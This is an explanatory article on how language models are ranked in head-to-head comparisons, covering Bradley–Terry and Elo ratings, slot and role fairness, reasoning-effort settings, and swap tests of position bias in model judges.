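# Fairness and Stability in Head-to-Head Comparisons of Language Models

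## How language models are compared head to head

A head-to-head comparison gives two language models the same task, or has them play against each other, and records which did better. Many such results can be combined into a ranking. The method spread because most requests to a chatbot, such as writing a letter of complaint, have no answer key, so a program can't mark the responses as it would a multiple-choice exam. People can judge them, but not on a common scale. One volunteer's seven out of ten is another's five, though both can say which of two letters they would rather send. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs for this reason. Fixed exams also become less useful over time, because their questions leak into training data and they no longer separate models once every model scores near 100%. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives this as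 one reason to use games.

A head-to-head result shows only that one model beat another on a particular occasion, under a particular arrangement. Some details of that arrangement have nothing to do with how good the models are, such as which answer appears on the left, which player moves first, or, in some contests, which side asks the questions and which answers.

### Two formats

In an answer comparison, a judge reads two finished answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Neither model is given the other's answer. For example, someone might ask for a polite email turning down a wedding invitation. They see two emails without the names of the models that wrote them, and the names appear only after they vote for one. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, describes this procedure in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. According to Chiang and colleagues, voters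 who could not decide in the 2024 version could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seemed better.

In an interactive match, what one model does changes the situation the other faces. Chess is the simplest example. The models take turns, White moves first, and the rules determine who won. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a match with less equal sides, the party game Werewolf. Using only conversation, a team of villagers tries to work out which players are secretly werewolves, and the werewolves try to avoid being found out. Other interactive matches include debates, negotiations, and duels in which one model writes problems for the other to solve.

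### The parts of a comparison

Both formats have the same parts. The contestants are the models being ranked, and the judge is the person or model that decides which contestant did better. A slot is the position a contestant occupies, and a role is a task that only one side has.

| Part | Answer comparison | Interactive match |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | Two models, usually anonymous | Two models, or two teams |
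| Prompt or task | The user's request | The rules and the starting position |
| Slots | Left or right, first or second | White or Black, first or later to speak |
| Roles | None: both answer the same prompt | None in chess; villager and werewolf in Werewolf |
| Judge | A voter or a language model | Often nobody, because the rules decide; a debate needs one |
| Scoring rule | Win 1, tie 0.5, loss 0 | The same, or a quantity such as chips won |
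| Method of aggregation | A statistical fit to all the votes | A fit, a league table or a knockout |

Slots and roles are easy to confuse. Chess has two slots but no roles, because White and Black have the same job and differ only in who moves first. In the game Werewolf, werewolf and villager are roles, because they have different jobs and the werewolf knows things the villager does not.

Order affects answer comparisons and interactive matches differently. In an answer comparison, presentation order, the order in which the judge sees the answers, can affect only the judge, for instance through position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In an interactive match, turn order affects the contestants themselves, which makes its effect on the result harder to check. If two finished emails are swapped and an otherwise consistent judge reverses the verdict, the placement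 is the likely cause, because the text is unchanged. But two chess players who swap colours play a new game with new moves, so if the winner changes, it takes many more games to tell whether moving first matters or the second game merely went differently.

### From many results to one ranking

A contestant's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, is a good summary when every pair of contestants meets equally often. Pairings in public arenas are far from even. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) analysed Chatbot Arena data in which 57 contestants shared 244,978 results, with between 954 and 30,416 per contestant. Chiang and colleagues also deliberately paired contestants of similar strength more often, because a vote between near equals provides more information than one with a predictable outcome. A strong contestant that often faces strong opponents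 then has a lower win rate than it would if it faced all opponents equally often.

The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each contestant *i* a strength θ*ᵢ* and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Equal strengths give 50%. Adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, so whoever does the fitting has to pin the scale down somewhere, for example by setting one contestant to zero. The fit itself looks for the strengths under which the recorded results would have been most probable. If *y*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ the chance from the formula above, the quantity to maximise is

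$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}}\; p_{ji}^{\,y_{ji}}$$

A common way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side.

Suppose A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four. Each result means odds of 3 to 1, or a difference in strength of about 1.1. The differences add up, so A leads C by about 2.2, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the fit predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time even if the two have never been compared. An arena can therefore rank dozens of models without comparing every pair many times. The main assumption is transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If C instead beats A as reliably as A beats B and B beats C, no set of strengths can represent all three results, and the fit gives the three models equal strength.

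Leaderboards rarely print θ. They convert it to the Elo scale, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The Elo scale uses the same curve in different units, with one unit of θ equal to about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points 76%, and 400 points about 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1500 on one leaderboard has no relation to 1500 on another with different contestants.

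The gaps at the top are now small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's digest of the Arena rankings, put the top two models on the overall board at 1507 ±5 and 1505 ±4 for the week ending September 6, 2026. A two-point lead gives the leader a 50.3% chance of beating the runner-up. The whole top ten scored 1492 or higher, so the leader would beat the tenth model no more than about 52% of the time. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth roughly seven Elo points, so a slot that favoured the runner-up by one percentage point throughout would have reversed the first two places.

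Elo's name also belongs to a way of calculating the ratings, one result at a time. After each result a contestant's rating changes by

$$R_i' = R_i + K\,(S_i - P_i)$$

where *S*ᵢ is the actual score (1, 0.5 or 0), *P*ᵢ is the expected score from the formula for the Elo scale, and *K* is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. Take A at 1500, B at 1400 and *K* = 32. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64) = 11.5 points and B loses as many. If B wins, 20.5 points pass from A to B, because the upset was the more surprising result. A tie costs A 4.5 points.

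The update is simple enough for a pocket calculator, but the final ratings depend on the sequence in which the results arrive. Two contestants that both start at 1500 and win one game each do not finish level: the winner of the later game ends about three points ahead. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tests this sensitivity with reshuffled sequences of 1,000 results. (The sequence of results in the record is a separate matter from presentation order and turn order.)

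Chatbot Arena first rated models with the sequential update. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used it in *Chatbot Arena* to rate nine models from about 4,700 votes. In December 2023 the site switched to a Bradley–Terry fit, and Arena gave two reasons. Chess federations need a method that can handle results as they arrive, whereas the site has the complete record and can fit everything at once. Recent games also deserve more weight in chess because players improve, while a released model mostly stays the same. Arena conceded that the second reason is weaker for a model that a company hosts and can change without notice. Press reports, including IT之家's, still call the scores Elo, although the sequential update no longer produces them.

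A rating from a limited number of votes is uncertain, and the figures after the ± sign measure that uncertainty. An analyst can estimate them with the bootstrap, which means re-drawing the recorded results at random many times, with repeats allowed, and refitting the ranking each time to see how far each contestant moves. LMArena, as Arena was then called, later replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives the intervals directly. Beside each rank, Arena now prints the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. It treats two contestants as tied when these ranges overlap, as they did for the two leaders in September 2026.

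Researchers compare whole rankings using rank correlation, which measures how alike two orderings are on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are the common versions. On the Chatbot Arena data, Daynauth and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the sequential Elo ranking and the Bradley–Terry ranking, but only 0.74 between the Elo ranking and one based on random walkers, which tend to move from losers towards winners. All three rankings used the same votes, so the differences came from the aggregation method alone.

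### Who runs such comparisons

The most prominent public preference arena started as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, then became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. At that time, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a public model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Public models usually have an equal chance of being selected for a battle, but new and leading models are selected more often, and Arena reweights the votes in the fit to correct for this.

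Arena now has separate leaderboards for text, code, search, documents, images and video, and not all of its rankings are based on votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Agent Arena opened in June 2026 to rank models that carry out longer tasks with tools. Its scores draw on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. Since May 2026 the older leaderboards have also included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, so Arena corrects for this in the Bradley–Terry fit.

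Automatic benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Zheng and colleagues describe an early one that tested the open model Vicuna. GPT-4 wrote the questions and judged the answers, and the result was a win rate. Chiang and colleagues name MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both from 2023, as the best-known benchmarks that use GPT-4 as a proxy for human opinion. Model judges are fast and inexpensive, so even the arenas built on human votes have started using them. In October 2026, Arena began using a model judge to decide which of an agent's failed commands were the agent's fault.

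The main public venue for comparing models at games is Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle opened in August 2025 with chess. Werewolf and poker followed in February 2026. The opening event was a knockout among eight models. A knockout is entertaining to watch and needs only seven pairings, but one unlucky pairing can eliminate a strong model. Google therefore based the leaderboard on an all-play-all system with over a hundred games for every pair. This requires at least 2,800 games for eight models and would require more than 43,000 for thirty.

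*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) addresses that cost with a system that ranks models continuously over ten games. A scheduler assigns most matches to pairs of models whose order is still uncertain, which reduced the amount of play by 61.9% in the eight games without teams. When fitting the rankings, the system balances the games so that a short game with thousands of results does not dominate a long one with few. A smaller field uses duels in which the competing models write the test questions as well as answer them.

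## What makes a comparison fair and what makes it stable

A comparison is fair if it is arranged so that nothing except the contestants' own performance separates the two sides. Suppose a duel is meant to have models write questions for each other, but one model does all the asking and the other all the answering. If the questioner wins, it might be the better model, or it might only have had the easier job. Repeating the duel a hundred times would not settle which, because the same side would have the same advantage every time. A ranking is stable if it survives changes in the details of the comparison. An unfair comparison can still produce a stable ranking, and a fair one can produce an unstable ranking.

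### Three conditions for fairness

A fair comparison needs slot symmetry, balance and equal resources.

Slot symmetry means that exchanging the contestants' slots exchanges the result and nothing else. If *i* beats *j* 60% of the time when *i* goes first, *i* should also beat *j* 60% of the time when it goes second:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ first}) = P(i \text{ beats } j \mid j \text{ first})$$

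*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives the condition for a judge that produces a graded score instead of a plain verdict as *y*ᵢⱼ = −*y*ⱼᵢ. Reversing the pair should flip the sign of the score without changing its size. The usual check is a swap test, which runs the same comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders. One reversed verdict is weak evidence that order matters, because an inconsistent judge reverses some verdicts even when the order stays the same. Separating the effect of order from this inconsistency takes several trials in each order.

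Many useful contests fail this condition. White moves first in chess, and a seller has a different job from a buyer. Counterbalancing corrects for this without changing the game, by giving each contestant each slot and each role equally often. Each match is still lopsided, but two matches with the roles exchanged are symmetric as a pair. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) traces the idea in game theory to Gale, Kuhn and Tucker, who in 1952 connected fairness with the premise that any participant might play any position.

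Roles can be balanced randomly or exactly. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) describes a construction in which chance assigns the roles before play, and each of two players gets a given role with probability one half. *LivingArena* (2026) balances roles exactly in its question duels, where each model in a pair plays each role once. Random assignment balances the roles only on average. In ten matches, the chance of an exact five–five split is about 25%, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven–three is 34%. Exact balance requires many more matches as players are added, because *n* players can fill *n* different roles in *n*! ways. Two players need two arrangements, and eight would need 40,320.

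Within each pair, each model must also question and answer equally often. Equal totals across all opponents are not enough, because a model could question only weak opponents and answer only strong ones, making it impossible to separate the effect of its role from the effect of its opponents' strength.

The third condition, equal resources, covers whatever else can help a contestant: time, tools, number of attempts, and how much it may reason before answering.

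A simple check on the first two conditions is to enter the same model twice. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) uses an equal share for each player as the natural baseline for a symmetric game with a fixed total payoff, so two copies of one model should each win half the matches. If the copy that moves first wins 70%, the excess is due to moving first.

### Stability under which change?

A ranking is stable only with respect to a particular change. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measurements of social bias in models, draws on generalizability theory, in which the researcher declares in advance the range of test items and conditions that the results are meant to cover. For rankings of models, four kinds of change matter most.

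| What changes | What stays fixed | Likely cause if the ranking moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same comparisons run again | Contestants, prompts, slots, judge | Chance in the models' output or the judge's verdicts |
| The sample of results | Contestants and arrangement | Too few results |
| The opponents | The contestants of interest and the tasks | Results that are not transitive, or uneven pairings |
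| Order or role | Contestants, tasks, judge | A slot effect |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines consistency as the stability of a judge's output over repeated trials with the same question, answers, answer order, instructions and judge settings. Changing the opponents is a broader test of stability. Daynauth and colleagues say a ranking method should be robust to uneven match-ups, because models with few matches are hard to rank.

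A comparison can pass one of these tests and still fail the others. The bootstrap, for example, covers only the second row of the table. Suppose a weaker model always occupies a favoured slot and wins 65% of 10,000 votes. Every re-drawn sample has the same arrangement, so the bootstrap gives an interval of about one percentage point on either side of 65%, even though the wrong model is ranked first.

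### Three imaginary judges

Extreme cases show how far apart the two properties are.

| Judge | Repeats its verdicts | Slot symmetry | Ranking after counterbalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | Always | None | Everyone ties, every time |
| Flips a coin | Half the time | Complete | A new random order each time |
| Always picks the longer answer | Always | Complete | The same order each time, by length |

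In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) give the example of a judge that always picks the first answer. It gets a perfect score for repeatability but is unfair because it has the largest possible position bias. They found a milder form of this combination in two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that judge code and calls it a "dangerous illusion of reliability".

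Counterbalancing makes even a judge that always picks the first answer fair. Each contestant appears first in half of its comparisons and wins only those, so every contestant finishes on 50% and the result contains no information about the models. The judge does not respond to quality, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) treats as a second requirement. A valid judge, in the paper's definition, keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and changes its verdict when an edit alters that quality. The paper proves that these two properties are independent. In its tests, judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

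The coin-flipping judge also meets the fairness conditions, since every contestant has a 50% chance of winning in either slot, but its rankings are worthless because they depend only on luck. With two contestants and an odd number of comparisons, one must come out ahead, and a second run reverses the order half the time. With more comparisons, both win rates approach 50%, but luck still determines which contestant is ahead.

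Fairness and stability are necessary for a useful ranking but not sufficient. A judge that prefers longer responses can pass every test of both, and its ranking still might not measure anything a user cares about.

### A slot effect that is the same for everyone

Statisticians studied slot effects long before anyone ranked language models. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. It suits taste tests, where the sample served first may have an advantage, and sports, where the home team usually has one. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply the same extension to language models that judge answers.

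The extension is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, where zero means an even chance. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets the log-odds of *i* beating *j* equal to the difference in strength, θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*. The extended model adds one number, *g*, for the advantage of being first:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \begin{cases}\theta_i-\theta_j+g & \text{if } i \text{ is first}\\ \theta_i-\theta_j-g & \text{if } j \text{ is first}\end{cases}$$

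A negative *g* favours the second slot. When two contestants are equal, the one in the first slot wins 73% of the time at *g* = 1 and 95% of the time at *g* = 3.

Take a better model that leads by 0.4, which is worth a 60% chance of winning when slots don't matter.

| Slot effect *g* | Better model first | Better model second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 58% |
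| 3 | 97% | 7% | 52% |

Without counterbalancing, even *g* = 1 can make the weaker model appear better. If the weaker model always goes first, it wins 65% of the time. With counterbalancing, the better model stays ahead however large *g* is. Let *d* be a model's strength minus its opponent's, and let σ be the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The model's average win rate over the two orders exceeds one half when σ(*d* + *g*) + σ(*d* − *g*) > 1. Since 1 − σ(*x*) = σ(−*x*), this is the same as σ(*d* + *g*) > σ(*g* − *d*), which holds exactly when *d* is positive because σ is increasing.

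Counterbalancing protects the order of the two models, then, but not the size of the gap. Cai and colleagues give a formula for the loss. If *p*₀ is the better model's chance without a slot effect and *p̄* the average over both orders, then

$$\bar p-\tfrac12=\left(p_0-\tfrac12\right)\frac{1-t^2}{1-u^2t^2},\qquad u=\tanh\tfrac d2,\quad t=\tanh\tfrac g2$$

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The fraction is below 1 whenever *g* differs from zero. In the example it is 0.79 for *g* = 1 and 0.19 for *g* = 3. On the Elo scale, a true lead of 69 points looks like 55 points in the first case and 13 in the second.

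A smaller visible gap takes more data to detect. With no slot effect, the better model's expected lead equals its 95% margin of error after about 95 comparisons. With a large slot effect (*g* = 3), this takes about 540 comparisons if the slots are exactly counterbalanced. It takes about 2,800 if the slots are assigned at random each time and the analysis ignores them, because random assignment balances the slots only on average and the chance imbalance adds noise.

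The shrinkage also distorts the ratings slightly, because it is milder for wide gaps than for narrow ones and the averaged win rates therefore no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the earlier example, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time and A beat C 90% of the time. With *g* = 3 and both orders averaged, these figures fall to 56%, 56% and 65%, but a Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two would predict 61% for the third. At *g* = 1 the mismatch is only about one percentage point, and Cai and colleagues note that for small effects averaging acts almost like a plain rescaling. Averaging the log-odds instead avoids the problem. The log-odds for the 80% and the 35% are 1.4 and −0.6, which average to exactly 0.4.

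### A slot effect that differs by model

So far *g* has been the same for all contestants. But some models may gain more from going first than others, just as some sports teams gain more from playing at home. Butler and Whelan treat "team *i* at home" and "team *i* on the road" as separate competitors. Applied to models, this gives contestant *i* a strength *a*ᵢ in the first slot or role and *b*ᵢ in the second. The log-odds that *i* beats *j* are then *a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ when *i* goes first and *b*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ when they swap.

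The earlier argument carries over. Across the two matches *i* wins more than half the time exactly when

$$\frac{a_i+b_i}{2}>\frac{a_j+b_j}{2}$$

A balanced design therefore ranks the two models by each one's average strength across slots. An advantage shared by all models adds the same amount to every average and cancels out, but an advantage specific to one model still affects the difference between the averages.

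Suppose two models negotiate prices. Model A has a strength of 1.0 as a seller and −0.2 as a buyer, an average of 0.4. Model B has a strength of 0.3 in both roles. A gets the better deal 67% of the time when it sells to B and 38% of the time when it buys from B. Overall, A gets the better deal 52% of the time, so it ranks first. But a company looking for a purchasing agent should choose B, because B gets the better deal 57% of the time when buying from a seller with a strength of zero, and A only 45%.

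Role scores, which count a contestant's results in one role only, show this difference. If every contestant faces the same opponents and the slot effect is the same for all, the rankings from first-slot and second-slot results agree, apart from chance. If the effect differs by model, the two rankings can disagree, as they do here, where A leads among sellers and B among buyers.

### Bias, or ability in a role?

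People disagree about whether to call such a difference bias. Those who do argue that a ranking should describe the models, whereas the organiser assigns the slots. Scheuneman's 1979 definition from educational testing, which appears in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), follows the same logic. Under it, a test question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. By analogy, two models of equal ability should have the same chance of winning in any given slot, and if they don't, the results reflect something other than ability.

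This argument is close to conclusive for finished answers, because presentation order can affect only the judge. For example, a judge that skims the second answer would penalise models that put their best material near the end, even though their answers are no weaker for being shown second.

In interactive matches, different roles require different skills. A model may be good at asking hard questions but poor at answering them, or good at selling but poor at buying. Correcting for this difference would discard some of the information the contest was set up to collect. Testing specialists face the same choice when a question draws on a secondary trait as well as the main one. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) advises that the question can be kept if the secondary trait is part of what the test should measure, and should be removed if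 it is not.

Results alone cannot settle whether an advantage should count toward a model's rank. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related point about judges that prefer elaborate answers. It models each answer's score as its quality plus a bonus for elaboration. Raising the quality of elaborate answers and shrinking the bonus by the same amount leaves every predicted result unchanged. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the data contained no information about how to divide the score between quality and bonus, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. A shared slot effect can be separated from quality because the same two answers can appear in both orders. Role strengths can also be estimated, so the results can show how much better A sells than it buys, but whether selling should count depends on the purpose of the ranking.

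Whether an advantage from position or role counts as bias depends on what the ranking is meant to predict. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies this principle to judges that compare two prompts. It attaches validity to a declared combination of outcome, prompts, target population and sampling plan, never to the judge alone. A person who uses a chatbot at home sees only one answer, so an advantage from appearing on the left predicts nothing about that use and counts as bias. Buyer and seller roles, however, exist outside the test. A ranking of purchasing agents should therefore use the buyer's score, while a ranking of all-round negotiators should weight the roles by how often users will need them. Equal weights assume that users will need both equally often.

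Turn order in a debate is harder to classify. A model that does better when it speaks last may be good at rebuttal, or the judge may remember the last speech best. Skill at rebuttal should carry over to other judges, but an advantage that depends on one judge's memory may not.

### Reasoning effort and other resources

Symmetric slots and balanced roles do little to make a comparison fair if one model can reason for much longer than the other. Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, usually through an ordered setting such as low or high. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) and *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) have models write puzzles and mathematics problems, respectively, for one another. Each test included the same models at different reasoning settings. Both report Elo ratings, which are comparable only within each test.

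| Test | Model | High effort | Low effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | GPT-5.5 | 1445 | 739 | 706 |
| The Token Games | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1280 | 1045 | 235 |
| MathDuels | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1919 | 1503 | 416 |
| MathDuels | GPT-5.4 | 1870 | 1637 | 233 |
| MathDuels | Gemini 3 Flash | 1673 | 1245 | 428 |
| MathDuels | GPT-5.4-mini | 1570 | 1329 | 241 |

These differences are much larger than the two-point gap at the top of Arena's table. GPT-5.5 falls from second place to fourteenth among 18 contestants, and on the Elo scale its high-effort version would score about 98% against its low-effort version. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from first place to eleventh among 19.

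Lowering effort reduces some models' scores more than others', so it also changes their order. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 165 points at high effort, although their uncertainty intervals overlap slightly, but trails it by 306 at low effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 49 points at high effort, again with overlapping intervals, and trails it by 134 at low effort. An organiser who ran one model on high and its rival on low could produce almost any result. Repeating the tournament with the same settings would not expose the problem. Henniger and Poesia ran theirs three times, with each contestant's setting fixed, and the rankings agreed closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between runs.

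The effect of lowering effort also depends on the role. When GPT-5.5 went from high effort to low, the share of its opponents' valid puzzles that it solved fell only from 98% to 89%, but the share of rounds it won as a puzzle writer fell from 38% to less than 10%. A test that used GPT-5.5 only as a solver would have made the two settings look fairly similar.

Setting both models to "high" effort does not give them equal resources, because the amount of reasoning behind that label differs between models, and so does the cost. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), developers train these settings in different ways, largely with rewards that depend on length, and nothing in that training guarantees that a higher setting beats a lower one on every task.

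Giving every model the same output limit favours models that reason briefly. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four open models the same exam questions under seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% with 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS scored highest of the four with 4,096 tokens, at 95%. On harder competition problems, GPT-OSS also did best at the highest limit, solving 71%. However, on the competition problems for which all four models finished their answers, Qwen-3 32B did best, with 87%. On the other problems, Qwen-3 had often hit the limit while still reasoning, before it gave an answer.

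Guedes de Souza and Panisson accept both a measure of what a model can do within a budget and a measure of what it can do given enough tokens. To be fair, the organiser must choose one and apply it to every model. The Token Games entered the low-effort versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as separate contestants, so each of its ratings applies to a model at a particular setting.

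## How the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict

The order in which two models' answers appear can decide which one wins, even when the models have equal resources. Language models that act as judges often fail the swap test, meaning they change their verdict when the order of the answers is reversed. In a 2026 test of eight such judges, even the most consistent one changed about a quarter of its verdicts.

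### The swap test

The test needs a question and two finished answers, X and Y.

1. Show the judge the question with X first and Y second, and record the verdict.
2. Start a fresh conversation, so that the first verdict is not in view, and show the same question and instructions with Y first and X second.
3. Translate both verdicts from slots into answers. Judges usually reply with a label, such as "A" for the first answer, so a judge that replies "A" both times has picked X once and Y once.
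4. Compare the two. If the judge picked the same answer twice, the verdict survived the swap. If it picked the same slot twice, the verdict followed the position.

If the judge may declare a tie, a tie should remain a tie after the answers swap places. A judge that picks X in one order and declares a tie in the other is only partly consistent. Researchers count such cases differently, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

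*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses three measures to describe how a judge behaves under this test. The invented results below are enough to calculate all three. The judge saw each pair three times with X first and once with Y first.

| Comparison | X first, three runs | Y first | Effect of the swap (first run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, X, X | X | Same answer |
| 2 | X, X, X | X | Same answer |
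| 3 | Y, Y, Y | Y | Same answer |
| 4 | X, X, X | X | Same answer |
| 5 | Y, Y, Y | Y | Same answer |
| 6 | Y, Y, X | Y | Same answer |
| 7 | Y, Y, Y | X | Second slot twice |
| 8 | Y, Y, Y | X | Second slot twice |
| 9 | Y, X, Y | X | Second slot twice |
| 10 | X, X, X | Y | First slot twice |

Repetition stability measures whether the judge repeats itself when nothing changes. For each comparison, take the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, then average over all comparisons. With *N* comparisons, *n*ⱼ runs of comparison *j*, and *c*ⱼₖ runs that ended in verdict *k*,

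$$RS=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_k c_{jk}}{n_j}$$

Eight comparisons in the table have a share of 1, and comparisons 6 and 9 have a share of 2/3, so the repetition stability is 0.93.

Position consistency is the share of comparisons in which the same answer wins in both orders. Here it is 6 out of 10, or 0.6. Other papers report the remainder, 0.4, as a conflict rate, a swap error or an inconsistency rate.

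Preference fairness measures which slot gains from the inconsistent verdicts. Let *f* be the number of comparisons in which the judge picked the first slot twice, *s* the number in which it picked the second slot twice, and *n* the number of all comparisons. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of the inconsistent cases, subtract, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1:

$$PF=\frac1n\left(s\cdot\frac{s}{s+f}-f\cdot\frac{f}{s+f}\right)=\frac{s-f}{n}$$

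The simpler form on the right follows because *s*² − *f*² = (*s* − *f*)(*s* + *f*). In the table, *s* = 3 and *f* = 1, so the preference fairness is 0.2. Zero means no lean, a positive value means a lean towards the second answer, and a negative value means a lean towards the first, so a higher value does not mean a fairer judge, despite the name.

A judge that always picks the first answer would have a repetition stability of 1, a position consistency of 0 and a preference fairness of −1. A judge that flips a coin would have a position consistency of 0.5, so a judge that scores below 0.5 is less consistent than chance.

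Repetition stability also shows how many reversals could be due to chance. Suppose order has no effect, and the judge picks X with probability *q* every time. Two runs then disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), while over three runs the average share of the most common verdict falls short of 1 by *q*(1 − *q*). Chance should therefore reverse about twice as many verdicts as the shortfall in repetition stability, or fewer if the judge can also declare ties. In the table, twice the shortfall is 13%, but 40% of verdicts changed.

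### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that the order of two answers can decide which model wins. The study compared answers by the open model Vicuna-13B with answers by ChatGPT on 80 questions, using GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges. GPT-4 favored the first answer, so Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. ChatGPT had a much stronger bias toward the second answer, with Vicuna winning 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

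In the same year, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and checked the judges they used with it by swapping the order of the answers. Both papers tested models that are long out of date, but their method is still standard.

Shi and colleagues applied it on a larger scale, with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and over 150,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, they paired the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B. They also used DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, with a human solution as the fixed comparison. The table gives the MT-Bench results for five of the judges. The last column is twice the shortfall in repetition stability.

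| Judge | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness | Verdicts that changed | Most that chance explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 18% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 18% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 24% | about 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 43% | 22% |

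Chance explains less than half of the reversals for the first four judges and about half for Claude 3 Haiku. These estimates are rough because Shi and colleagues measured repetition stability on only a sample of the questions. GPT-4o is the clearest case, since it almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same but changed it for one pair in four when the order was reversed.

A judge's preference for the first or second slot on one set of tasks poorly predicts its preference on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it had a preference fairness of 0.22 and a position consistency of 0.76, which means it picked the second slot in both orders for about 23% of the pairs and the first slot in both orders for about 1%. GPT-4's preference fairness went from 0.02 on MT-Bench to −0.13 on DevBench, where it favored the first slot. Claude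 3 Haiku had the strongest preference on DevBench, picking the second slot in both orders for about three-quarters of the pairs.

### More recent judges

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on advertisements in chatbot answers. Its judges, which include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, compared two versions of the same answer with the same advertisement in different places, for example before the answer and after it. The 258 conversations yield 1,548 such pairs, and the judges saw each pair both with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored. For each pair they answered six questions, such as which version reads more naturally, which makes the advertisement easier to notice, and which they prefer overall.

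Swapping the order of the two answers changed 31.4% of the verdicts on average. The table averages each judge's swap error over the six questions and both labelling conditions. Its last two columns show how often the judge chose the first version overall, leaving out ties.

| Judge | Swap error | First version chosen, ad labelled | First version chosen, ad unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 24.4% | 47% | 44% |
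| GPT-5.4 | 24.5% | 49% | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.1% | 47% | 48% |
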